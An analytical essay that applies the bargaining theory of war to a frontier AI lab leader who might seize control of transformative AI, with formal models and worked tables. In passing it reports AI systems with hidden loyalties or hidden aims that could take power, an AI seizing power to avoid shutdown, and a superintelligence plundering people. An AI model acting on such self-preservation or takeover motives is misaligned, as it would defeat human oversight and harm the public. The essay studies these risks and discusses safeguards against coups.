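# The bargaining theory of war applied to seizing control of transformative AI

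## Why do people fight over things they could divide?

The bargaining theory of war is a body of work in political science and economics that explains war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, such as a province, a throne or a share of a country's income. They can split it by agreement or fight over it, but fighting destroys part of it. The theory is an attempt to explain why they sometimes fight anyway. Baliga and Sjöström's survey of the field, *Causes of War* (2024), traces the approach to the economist Thomas Schelling. In 1960 Schelling used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to describe conflicts as bargaining problems. Both sides have an interest in avoiding a fight, but each wants the larger share.

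Most of this literature concerns states. The same reasoning bears on the newer question of when the head of a leading artificial intelligence company would try to take control of a very powerful AI system by force or fraud rather than accept a negotiated share of that control.

### The puzzle

The modern version of the theory starts with the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War brings heavy losses, and leaders know this beforehand, yet wars keep happening. One explanation is that leaders act irrationally. Another is that they get the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon thought both matter a great deal in practice, but he asked whether rational leaders who take all the losses into account could still end up fighting.

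Fearon argues that war can be a gamble worth taking and still be wasteful. This is his answer to the many historians who see no puzzle because they think most wars happen when leaders want them, having judged the gamble worth the losses. Suppose two countries fight for a year and end with a border ten miles west of the old one. If they had moved the border at the start, each would hold the same land and no one would have died in the fighting. This is true even if the winner considers the war a great success. Economists call an outcome inefficient when another possible outcome would leave everyone better off. Fearon calls war inefficient *ex post* because both sides can look back and see a less destructive way to reach the same result. They can't know in advance where the border will end up, but they know that fighting will bring losses, so both have a reason to look for a deal first.

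So even when a fight looks worth the losses, we still need to explain what prevented a deal that would have avoided them. Lawsuits raise the same question, because a trial costs both parties money that a settlement would save. Fearon points out that economists' research on why people go to court has developed in almost exactly the same way as research on why states go to war.

### The bargaining range

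The argument so far assumes that there is always a deal both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon proved this under fairly mild conditions, and the simplest version of the proof takes a few lines.

Two sides, A and B, want a prize of size 1. A deal gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, on the same scale as the prize. We assume for now that both sides care only about the average result, so half the prize is worth as much to them as an even chance of all of it.

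- For A, a fight is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, or p − cA. A prefers any deal with x above that.
- For B, a fight is worth 1 − p − cB. B prefers any deal that leaves it more, so 1 − x must exceed 1 − p − cB. Rearranged, x must be below p + cB.
- Both sides therefore prefer a deal to a fight whenever x lies between p − cA and p + cB.

That interval is the bargaining range. Each side's expected payoff from fighting is its reservation value, the least it will accept in a negotiation. The range is cA + cB wide, so it exists whenever fighting costs either side anything.

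Fearon illustrates this with two people who can keep 100 dollars if they agree how to split it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole 100. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30 dollars to each on average, so neither should accept less than 30. Every split from 31–69 to 69–31 leaves both better off than fighting, because agreeing saves the 40 dollars that the fight would cost them in total.

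If A is stronger and has an 80 percent chance of winning, a fight is worth 60 dollars to A and nothing to B, so the range runs from 60 to 100 dollars. It has moved 30 dollars in A's favour because strength roughly determines how much each side gets. It is still 40 dollars wide because, in this version of the model, the room for agreement depends on the cost of fighting, which hasn't changed.

The terms cA and cB express the costs of war relative to the stakes. Fearon notes that if two states have little to gain from beating each other, these terms are large even when the war itself would do little damage. As the prize grows, the same amount of property damage makes cA and cB smaller, which matters for AI because the prize could be enormous.

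### The same range in Powell's notation

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell models the costs of fighting differently. The fight destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the winner takes what remains. This model suits a contest over AI, where much of the damage would fall on the thing in dispute.

In the AI case, A is a lab leader, meaning the person or small group with effective command of a frontier AI company (one of the firms that build the most capable models). B is whoever the leader would have to overcome or bargain with, mainly the state, but also the board, the staff, rival companies and the public. The fight is an attempted seizure, in which the leader tries to take control by force, fraud or illegal means against the will of those entitled to a say. A deal is any agreed division of control, wealth or office that avoids the fight.

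The seizure succeeds with probability p and leaves the winner with 1 − d, so it is worth p(1 − d) to the leader, who will accept no less. Fighting is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to the other side. The most the other side will concede is whatever remains after it keeps that much for itself:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − d) = p(1 − d) + d.

The bargaining range runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d. It is exactly d wide.

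| Chance that the seizure succeeds (p) | Fraction destroyed (d) | Least the leader accepts | Most the other side concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.905 |

The row with p = 0.5 and d = 0.4 matches the 100-dollar example, in which the fight destroys 40 of the 100 dollars and the range runs from 30 to 70. The two notations give different ranges when the odds are uneven. Fearon's fighters each pay 20 dollars whether they win or lose, while in Powell's version the loser forfeits the prize and suffers nothing further. Powell's d therefore doesn't include a long prison sentence for a leader who tries and fails. Counting that sentence means subtracting it separately from what the leader expects to gain, which widens the range.

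Powell adds q, the share a side holds if nothing changes. He calls a side dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep q, which for the leader means p(1 − d) > q. Suppose the leader holds a tenth of the prize and the other figures are as in the 100-dollar example. Fighting is worth 0.3 to the leader, so it is dissatisfied. The other side can offer 0.3 and keep 0.7, which is well below the 0.9 it holds now but more than the 0.3 it would expect from fighting. Powell shows that if both sides know the relevant facts and the deal will hold, giving a dissatisfied opponent its reservation value leaves a side exactly d better off than fighting, however large the concession. The two sides cannot both be dissatisfied, because their reservation values add up to 1 − d and their present shares add up to 1.

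This argument doesn't determine which deal in the range the two sides will reach. If the other side makes a single final offer, it offers p(1 − d) and keeps the whole saving. If the leader could make the final demand, the leader would ask for p(1 − d) + d and keep the saving instead. The range also doesn't show who deserves what. The leader's reservation value depends on how likely a seizure is to succeed and how much damage it would do, so a leader with no right to any share can still have a high one.

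### What the result assumes

Fearon lists three assumptions behind the proof and considers none of them especially strong.

The argument requires that there be one true probability of winning, but not that the two sides agree on it. If each person in the 100-dollar example felt certain of victory, each would expect 80 dollars from fighting, and no split of 100 dollars gives both of them 80. But they cannot both be right, and rational opponents know this. There is still a deal that both would prefer to fighting if they knew the true odds, even if neither can identify it.

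The argument assumes that neither side likes risk, meaning that each likes a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Caution makes a deal easier, since a cautious person will give something up to avoid the risk as well as the damage of fighting. Baliga and Sjöström point out that, under this assumption, giving each side a share equal to its chance of winning always works. Each side gets for certain what it would have won on average by fighting, and avoids the damage. A leader who loves risk might turn this down. Fearon compares such a person to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many heads of state have been like that, with Hitler as a possible exception, because leaders normally want to keep the territory and power they already have. It is less clear how well this applies to people who have built companies against very long odds. Powell finds that even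 a gambler would in principle do better with a lottery that has the same odds as war and no destruction, but it is difficult to make the loser accept the result.

The prize must also be divisible, so that some possible deal falls inside the range. Fearon thinks most disputes meet this condition, because they involve several issues and because one side can pay the other to make up any difference. The United States, for example, bought Alaska from Russia and the Louisiana territory from France. A throne is harder to share, and arguably so is command of a single dominant AI system.

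Baliga and Sjöström note that the standard model also simplifies by assuming that each side acts like one person, nobody misperceives anything, arming costs nothing, and a single decisive fight settles the dispute. Researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions, but doing so makes the mathematics more complicated.

### Lawlessness and expected gain

Two familiar explanations of war look weaker once the bargaining range is in view.

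One explanation is anarchy, which in this literature means that no authority can enforce agreements. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1959 that wars occur because nothing exists to prevent them. Fearon accepts that states, unlike people in a well-ordered country, have no government above them to punish organised violence. But the freedom to use force doesn't explain why states use it when a deal would spare them the losses of fighting. Anarchy explains a war only when someone can show how the lack of an enforcer prevented a particular deal. Similarly, a gap in the law that left a lab leader free to attempt a seizure would not by itself explain why the leader attempted one.

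The other is that people fight when they expect to gain by it. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita built an influential formal theory on this idea, in which war can be rational if both sides expect more from fighting than from staying at peace. But a fight has to be worth more than the best deal available, not just more than zero or the present arrangement. In the 100-dollar example, a fight has an expected value of 30 dollars for each person, and both should still refuse it because an even split would give them 50. Overlooking the best available deal is the most common mistake in informal discussions of power grabs. Someone works out that a lab leader would do better by seizing control than by carrying on as before, and concludes that a rational leader would seize it. In Powell's terms, the calculation shows only that p(1 − d) exceeds q, which means that the leader is dissatisfied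 and has a credible threat, so the other side has a reason to offer something.

### What can block a deal

If a range of deals always exists, a rational explanation of fighting has to say why the parties miss it. Fearon considers three candidates.

*Private information* is something one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. The two sides could end this ignorance by telling each other the truth, but each has a reason to mislead. A side can get a better deal by looking stronger than it is, or sometimes gain by hiding its strength until it strikes. Neither can take the other's word, so one of them may demand more than the other will accept.

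A *commitment problem* arises when both sides prefer a deal to fighting and one of them would later gain by breaking it. If nobody can hold that side to its promise, the other may fight immediately.

*Indivisibility* means that a party can hold only all of a prize or none of it. The bargaining range still exists in theory, but no possible division falls inside it. Fearon found this the least convincing of his candidate explanations, and Powell later argued that it is really a commitment problem.

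Fearon concluded that private information and commitment problems are really the only two routes to war between rational states that each act as one person. Baliga and Sjöström give some reason to think this list is slightly too short. In one model they survey, neither side has private information, but each can try to bind itself irrevocably to a tough demand, for instance by moving soldiers into disputed land. Each attempt succeeds only some of the time. If the drawbacks of trying are small enough, both sides try, and when both succeed, their demands are incompatible and they fight. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, war follows 9 percent of the time. Both sides would do better to agree beforehand not to use such tactics, but the tactics are already part of how they bargain.

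### Transformative AI and the lab leader

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the largest past technological revolutions. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, compared it to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most readers underestimate what this means because they think of the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. The economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, define it as AI that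 lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people can. Writing in September 2026, they judged that the transformation had not yet happened. They expect that, without redistribution, a narrow group would capture most of the gains, probably including the owners of AI labs and data centres. In the model's terms, the prize is extremely large, and a lab leader's q may also be large before anyone seizes anything.

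A related idea is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure rivals that fear its AI, Patell and Guest (2026) also require that the holder be able to keep this position indefinitely. They doubt that AI could give any country such an advantage, because the country would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, below a disastrous level. But they add that a rival's fear of such an advantage could be dangerous even if the advantage is impossible.

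In the bargaining model, an advantage of this kind would bring p close to 1, which moves the range towards the leader without closing it. If nobody could put up a serious fight, it might also bring d close to 0, and the range would then shrink to almost nothing. Because of this second effect, Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model only to AI systems of roughly human-level power. Strategic models of conflict don't apply to people who step on anthills, he writes, because the costs of conflict fall away as the gap in power grows. A lab leader who could take everything at no cost would have little to gain from any deal beyond avoiding any remaining risk of failure.

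Short of that extreme, a lab leader's choice has the parts that the model requires. The leader and the other side want the same prize, and the leader already holds some share of it through stock, office and influence over what the company builds. A seizure might succeed or fail, and it would probably destroy part of the prize, because staff would leave, governments would cut off chips or power, and allies and customers would turn away. The parties can also talk beforehand, and they have money, legal rights and public office to trade. The two sides in the model, A and B, don't have to be countries. Powell includes mounting a coup and starting a civil war, along with preventive attack, among the uses of power that can lock in a share of a prize while destroying part of it. Goldstein has applied the model to conflict between AI systems and humanity, and Patell and Guest have applied its ideas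 about credible promises to rival states. Neither work treats the person in charge of the company as the one who might fight, so the step from coups to lab leaders is an inference. It also relies on the model's assumption that each side behaves like a single rational person.

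## What deal could a lab leader be offered, and how much would both sides gain?

The model has three inputs for a lab leader: p, the chance that a seizure succeeds; d, the fraction of the prize that a fight destroys; and q, the leader's present share. Their values depend on how a seizure would work, which is the subject of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

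### What a seizure would involve

The coup report assumes AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, surpassing the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. It treats heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup with such AI.

Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order. Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could remove this check. A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only the leader. AI systems could have hidden loyalties that persist after a government or an army adopts them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. A lab leader in one of these positions might turn the state's own automated forces against it, build a force in secret, or use superior political advice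 and persuasion to take power by more familiar means. The force would not have to be large, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

To resist the leader, a board can dismiss them, staff can refuse to help or can warn outsiders, and rival companies can keep the leader's technical lead small. The state can investigate, prosecute and use force. The public can vote, strike and boycott. Forethought expects automation to weaken strikes and civil disobedience in particular, because AI could do the work that people withheld. A company that no longer depended on its staff would also lose less if they walked out, so automation could both raise p and lower d.

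For a lab leader, p has to be the probability of both taking control and keeping it. Forethought warns that AI systems with hidden aims might help someone gain power and then seize it for themselves, a danger few earlier plotters faced. A leader who doubts the loyalty of the company's AI should therefore set p lower than the balance of force suggests.

### What the other side could offer

The coup report is about prevention and doesn't discuss terms, so the terms suggested here are mostly inferred. Wealth is the simplest thing to offer, as extra shares, a payment or lower taxes. The leader could also be offered a position, such as a guaranteed term as head of the company or a seat on a public body that oversees AI. Another possibility is a veto over, say, military uses of the company's systems or the decision to train a more powerful one. A veto would cost little money and might matter a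 great deal to a leader who distrusts the government's judgement.

A deal could also promise a share of what AI later makes possible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers agreements about resources that nobody owns yet, such as permits to capture some of the Sun's energy or titles to distant stars. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities.) The article's main example is a deal between the United States and China, but it adds that the reasoning could apply to companies and individuals.

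In the model, the leader's share x measures the combined value of all these terms, not a percentage of votes or dollars. A package can be worth more to the leader than the other side loses by granting it. For example, a veto might matter a lot to the leader but rarely obstruct anyone. Such packages make the bargaining range wider than d.

Some of these terms are hard for a democracy to offer. Forethought notes that most democracies forbid the sale of votes because they want people to have equal political influence regardless of wealth. Giving someone public office in return for not staging a coup is open to much the same objection. A government that made the offer openly might also encourage others to become threatening.

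### How an insider differs from an AI system

The philosopher Goldstein has published the closest application of the model, to war between humanity and AI systems. He considers AI systems that can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. He defines war as any large, sustained and violent conflict, including civil war, so the AI systems don't need their own government to fight one. He assumes both sides act rationally and calls this a worst case, because war could then break out even if everyone plays their best strategy.

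In Goldstein's example, one side has an even chance of winning (p = 0.5) and a war would destroy 20 percent of the resources (d = 0.2), so fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to that side. He mistakenly gives the bargaining range as p(1 − d) to (1 − p)(1 − d), but the second expression is what the opponent expects from fighting. With his numbers, both ends would be 0.4, leaving nothing to bargain over. The upper end should be 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), which is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

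Goldstein concludes that deals between humans and AI would be unusually fragile, but several of his reasons apply less strongly to deals with a human executive.

Goldstein suggests that AI systems may care little about territory or physical resources, which makes it hard to know what to offer them. A lab leader presumably wants things that people already trade, such as money, standing and safety. Goldstein would also give AI systems property rights, contract rights and a place in democratic politics, so that they gain more from peace, but a lab leader in a democracy already has all of these and could lose them. Goldstein also worries that many people will see AI systems as docile servants, assume humanity would certainly win, and never think of negotiating, whereas governments negotiate with company heads all the time.

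An AI and a lab leader also face different outcomes if they don't fight. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models a self-interested AI that humans may shut down and asks when it would seize power instead of cooperating. Such an AI may cease to exist if it stays peaceful. A lab leader who stays peaceful and loses the job is still free and probably very rich, which makes q larger and a fight less attractive.

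### When the present share is too small

Under the test in Powell's 2006 article, a leader is dissatisfied when p(1 − d) is greater than q, where p is the chance that a seizure succeeds, d is the share of the prize it would destroy, and q is the share that the leader's present position is worth. Suppose p is 40 percent, d is 25 percent, and q is 5 percent. The expected value of a seizure is then 30 percent of the prize, so the leader is dissatisfied. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for a real company.

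- A seizure is worth 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 to the leader. That is six times q, so the leader is dissatisfied.
- Fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 to the other side, which would therefore concede up to 0.55.
- Both sides prefer any share for the leader between 0.30 and 0.55 to a fight.

A deal at the midpoint gives the leader 0.425 and leaves the others 0.575, so each side gets 0.125 more than it would by fighting. The others may not see this as a gain, since they hold 0.95 today.

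When q is this small, even a leader with poor odds can be dissatisfied. With a quarter of the prize at risk, any chance of success above 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or about 7 percent, is enough. This threshold doesn't include punishment for failure. Suppose prison and disgrace would be as bad for the leader as losing a fifth of the prize. A seizure with a 40 percent chance of success is then worth 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the leader needs a chance of at least 26 percent to prefer seizure to the present arrangement. Punishment therefore discourages leaders with poor odds most and has little effect on those who are nearly certain to win.

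Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, models two states that take turns proposing a division of territory. Either can attack instead of answering a proposal. If the present division is close to what each state would expect from fighting, neither has enough to gain from force, and the probability of war is zero. As the gap between the present division and the expected outcome of fighting grows, the probability of war generally rises, provided that each side is unsure how willing the other is to fight. An even balance of power is therefore safe only when the two sides' holdings are also about even.

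*A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) separates political power, which determines what a party receives without fighting, from military power, which determines what it can take by force. It finds that a mismatch between the two is a key driver of war. The idea fits a lab leader fairly well. Share ownership, company rules and the law determine the leader's political power, and they change slowly. Better AI could, within months, increase what the leader can take by force.

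The other side can narrow the gap by giving the leader more or by making a seizure less likely to succeed. Forethought's coup report takes the second approach, recommending that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check those systems for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest capabilities among several independent parties. It also suggests that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity. Safeguards like these also reduce what the other side has to concede. If they cut p from 0.4 to 0.1 in the example above, the leader's minimum falls from 0.30 to 0.075.

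### What caution is worth

So far we have assumed that both sides care only about the average result, but most people don't treat very large stakes that way. A first million dollars changes someone's life more than a tenth million does. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, under which each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same amount to a person, however much they already have.

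Forethought uses this assumption in its example of the United States and China. Each country controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. At even odds, each country can expect about 5,000 units on average. But if each values its resources by their base-10 logarithm, 10,000 units have a value of 4 and 1 unit has a value of 0, so the gamble has an average value of 2, the same as 100 units for certain. Each country would therefore accept any deal that guarantees it more than 100 units, and an even split gives each of them 5,000.

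The contest in this example destroys nothing (d = 0 in Powell's notation), so two sides that cared only about their average outcome would gain nothing from a deal. The whole gain comes from removing the risk of ending up with almost nothing. The table below applies the example to a lab leader and adds a risk-neutral leader, who values each extra unit as much as the last.

| Chance that the leader wins | Least a cautious leader accepts | Least a cautious other side accepts | Left to divide between two cautious sides | Least a risk-neutral leader accepts |
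|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 1% | 98% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 39.8% | 0.03% | 60.2% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 63.1% | 0.02% | 36.9% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 91.2% | 0.01% | 8.8% | 99% |

If both sides are cautious, both would accept an even split as long as the leader's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent. A risk-neutral leader would refuse an even split as soon as its odds were better than even, but some deal could still be possible because a cautious opponent would give up a lot to avoid the gamble. At even odds, the risk-neutral leader needs a 50 percent share and the opponent would settle for 1 percent, which leaves 49 percent to divide. Most of that could easily go to the leader, who has less to fear if the talks fail.

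The assumption about utility has an even larger effect on whether the leader wants to fight at all. Forethought assumes that one country is bound to dominate if there is no deal, but a lab leader can usually carry on as before. Suppose carrying on means keeping 10 units permanently, while fighting yields 10,000 units if it succeeds and leaves the leader with 1 if it fails. A risk-neutral leader would fight even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, but a leader with logarithmic utility would need a chance above 25 percent. If failure meant prison, and that was equivalent to having a hundredth of a unit, the leader with logarithmic utility would need a chance above 50 percent.

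Someone who wants a comfortable life and a secure reputation can have both with a small share of the resources at stake. Forethought points out that people with impartial moral aims may value resources more nearly in proportion to their quantity, since twice the resources can do roughly twice the good. A leader with a plan for the future of civilisation may always have a use for more, so a sincere idealist could be harder to satisfy than someone who is merely greedy. It's hard to know which description fits a given person.

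Two sides with different attitudes to risk can also make trades that leave both better off than a simple split. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie is risk-neutral and Bob is cautious, and each will receive 100 units if the economy turns out large and 10 if it turns out small, with equal probability. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units in the good case, and Annie agrees to give Bob 8 in the bad case. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. The guaranteed amount that Bob would accept in place of his gamble rises from 31.6 units to 35.5. Similarly, the other side could offer an ambitious lab leader a larger share of the gains if AI turns out to be extremely productive, in return for a guaranteed minimum for everyone else if it doesn't.

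Forethought argues that such deals are worth most when the parties make them early. With even odds, a deal between two cautious sides saves 98 percent of the total. If they wait a year and learn that one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, a deal saves only about 60 percent. News that brings the odds closer to even increases the saving, but on average that gain doesn't make up for the loss from news that makes them more lopsided. If the side that is ahead still wants to wait for better terms, the other side can offer it a larger share for agreeing now. For similar reasons, Forethought expects in its coup report that even powerful people will support safeguards while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power.

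### A much larger prize

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, takes the argument about diminishing returns further in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He argues that if AI will vastly increase the total supply of resources, getting a reasonable share matters much more than getting most of it.

We can calculate the effect with logarithms. Suppose two parties each hold half of today's resources and the total then grows a thousandfold. A party that keeps its half gains three powers of ten. If it takes 90 percent instead, it gains about 3.26, only 9 percent more. If the total grew by just 50 percent, taking 90 percent would more than double the gain from keeping half. If a failed grab left a party with what it has today, it would need a chance of success above 92 percent to prefer the grab to a certain half of the thousandfold total.

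This seems to contradict Fearon's point that a larger prize makes the costs of fighting relatively small. Which effect is stronger depends on the leader. For a risk-neutral leader, a prize a thousand times larger makes any fixed penalty a thousand times less important. But a leader who values each additional gain less than the last has much less reason to risk a good share for a bigger one.

Drexler says his argument works when people face one large choice about the future and understand beforehand how much there will be to share. He warns that a series of small choices is different. A lab leader is more likely to face a series, with a new model and a slightly larger lead every few months. Growth also helps less with goods whose value lies in having more than others do. Drexler thinks abundance can soften competition for status somewhat, but he says the desire for power over other people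 "remains problematic". Growth can't create a second position of supreme command, so his argument is weakest for leaders who want control for its own sake.

### When the leader is almost sure to win

Suppose the leader's chance of success is 95 percent and a seizure would destroy only 2 percent of the prize. The leader will accept no less than 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 of the prize. The others expect 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 from fighting, so they will concede up to 0.951. A deal is possible, but it saves only 2 percent of the prize and leaves the others with about 5 to 7 percent.

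A cautious leader might settle for less. In Forethought's example, a leader with a 95 percent chance of winning would accept a guaranteed share of about 63 percent. But the others are cautious too, and would accept 0.02 percent if necessary. Caution on both sides widens the range of deals both would accept, but it doesn't entitle the weaker side to a better one. If the leader can make a final offer, the others may end up with almost nothing and still prefer it to fighting.

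A peaceful outcome can therefore be very unfair. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski thought that a large imbalance of power favours peace, because the much stronger side "need not fight at all to get what it wants". Powell, who quotes him in the 1996 article, answers that a stronger side also demands more, which gives the weaker side more reason to resist. Even if Organski is right, the result is peaceful only because the weaker side gives in. A lab leader might obtain immunity from prosecution, exemption from oversight and control of public contracts without attempting a seizure, because the government could foresee that an attempt would succeed.

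People don't always give in when the model implies they should. Powell's 2006 article gives the example of Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. A public that learned how much its government had conceded to a company might react similarly.

A deal can also be unfair to people who had no part in making it. Forethought's case for early agreements depends on them benefiting everyone involved and hurting nobody else. A president and a lab leader could avoid a damaging fight by dividing power between themselves, while the legislature, the company's staff and the public lose. In the model, such a deal would look like a complete success. It could also closely resemble the coups by heads of state that Forethought's other report describes.

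### Would an all-powerful leader take everything?

Goldstein sets aside the extreme case in which the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting. Thompson (2025) examines that case in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* and finds that the stronger side may still have reasons for restraint. He models a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that cares nothing for human welfare and wants a resource that people produce. It can trade for the resource or steal it. The AI trades as long as people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

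When punishment no longer works, people may still be able to move to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. If there is nowhere to go, the AI still has a reason for restraint, because people who lose everything stop producing. For example, an AI might have to choose between taking 100 units this year and only 10 in each later year, or collecting 40 every year in tax. In Thompson's model, it chooses the tax if it values next year's income at least two thirds as much as this year's. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Even an AI with a single chance to take something may have to pay in advance, since people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive. The worst outcome happens only if the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave.

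In bargaining terms, Thompson has found a cost that doesn't shrink as the strong side gets stronger. If the prize includes what other people will produce in future, plunder destroys part of it even when nobody can fight back, so d stays above zero. The same would apply to a lab leader whose wealth depended on other people's work. A human leader is mortal and may be less patient than a machine, and so may care less about future production. But rival companies and countries would give at least some staff, customers and investors somewhere else to go.

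This kind of restraint still falls far short of giving people a fair share. Thompson calls the AI in this case a "rational autocrat" and accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient slave owner would give people food, medical care and education to the extent that this increased their output.

The threat to stop producing also depends on human work remaining valuable. Thompson argues that it could, even if AI were better at every task, because the AI's computing power might earn more elsewhere. That may keep people employed without paying them enough to live on. Forethought's coup report cites a rough estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could eventually fall from about 18 dollars an hour in 2025 to less than one dollar. Few people could live on a wage that competed with that. If machines replaced most workers, the threat would lose its force, so the public would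 get better terms from a lab leader who still needed its work.

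## When does secrecy about AI capabilities make a deal fail?

The calculations so far assumed that both sides had the same figures. In practice, the head of an AI company knows things about its systems that a government doesn't, and a government that underestimates those systems may offer too little. Talking may not correct the mistake because, as Fearon argues, each side can gain by misleading the other.

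### When both sides expect to win

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin with a disagreement about which side is stronger. Suppose a lab leader thinks a seizure has an 80 percent chance of success, while the government thinks it has a 30 percent chance and so puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, the leader wants at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of it and the government wants at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Together they want 1.2 times the whole prize, so their mutual optimism rules out any deal that would satisfy both. A little mutual optimism still leaves room for a deal, because avoiding a fight preserves the part of the prize it would destroy. In this example, a deal is possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 125 percent.

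Fearon considers three ways such estimates could arise. Pride or patriotism might bias them, which was largely Blainey's view. The contest might be so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions. Or one side might have private information, meaning it knows something the other doesn't. Only this third explanation is consistent with full rationality under the standard that the game theorist John Harsanyi set out in 1968, by which two rational people with the same information should give an uncertain event the same odds.

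Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that rational people who start from the same prior beliefs can't "agree to disagree": if their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge between them, the estimates must be the same. A leader who hears that a well-informed government still puts the odds at 30 percent should treat that estimate as evidence of what the government knows and revise its own, and the government should do the same with the leader's estimate.

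This standard is hard to meet because nobody has ever seized control of transformative AI, so there is no record of successes and failures to check an estimate against. Two careful analysts could read the same test results and still differ widely about what they imply for a struggle between a company and a state. Fearon finds such disagreements entirely plausible, but he classes them as bounded rationality, meaning that people reason as well as they can with limited abilities, and leaves them out of his theory. These disagreements limit what openness can achieve, since sharing the data won't settle an argument over what the data mean.

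### Gambling on a low offer

Suppose now that the leader knows whether it is strong or weak, but the other side doesn't. A strong leader's seizure would succeed with probability 0.8, and a weak leader's with probability 0.3. A fight would destroy a fifth of the prize in either case (d = 0.2), and the other side makes a single final offer.

- A strong leader needs at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A weak one needs 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.
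- If the other side offers 0.64, either kind of leader accepts, and the other side keeps 0.36.
- If it offers 0.24, a weak leader accepts and the other side keeps 0.76. A strong leader refuses and attempts a seizure, which leaves the other side with 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on average.

Let s be the chance that the leader is strong. The low offer is worth 0.76(1 − s) + 0.16s, or 0.76 − 0.6s, to the other side. This is more than 0.36 whenever s is below two thirds. At even odds, the low offer is worth 0.46 on average, so a rational government would make it. But half the time the offer would provoke a seizure that an offer of 0.64 would have prevented.

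Powell calls this a risk-return trade-off. A bigger offer makes a fight less likely but leaves less for the side making it, so that side's best offer usually carries some risk of a fight. How much risk is worth taking depends on the damage a fight would do. The table varies d for the same two kinds of leader.

| Fraction destroyed (d) | Least a strong leader accepts | Least a weak leader accepts | The low offer is the better gamble if the chance of a strong leader is below |
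|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.285 | 90% |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 67% |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 33% |

The other side is more willing to risk a low offer when a fight would destroy less. A government that deals with several AI companies has another reason to offer little. Fearon notes that a state may fight rather than make concessions if conceding would make others see it as an easy target.

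The government ignores a leader's claim to be strong, even when it is true, because a weak leader would say the same thing to raise the offer from 0.24 to 0.64. Fearon shows that when a government can bluff without penalty, its statements generally change neither the terms nor the risk of war. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister sincerely warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. A bluffing government would have said much the same, and three days earlier the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

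A signal of strength is convincing only if a weak leader would lose more by sending it than it would gain by passing for strong. States send such signals by mobilising troops or making public threats that would embarrass them if they backed down. In our example, a weak leader would give up as much as 0.40 to pass for strong. A strong leader has no reason to give up anything, because it gets 0.64 whether it fights or convinces the government. If the two sides instead split what they save by avoiding a fight, a strong leader could get 0.74 by convincing the government, so it would give up as much as 0.10 to do so. A useful signal would then have to take more than 0.40 from a weak leader but less than 0.10 from a strong one, and such signals may be rare.

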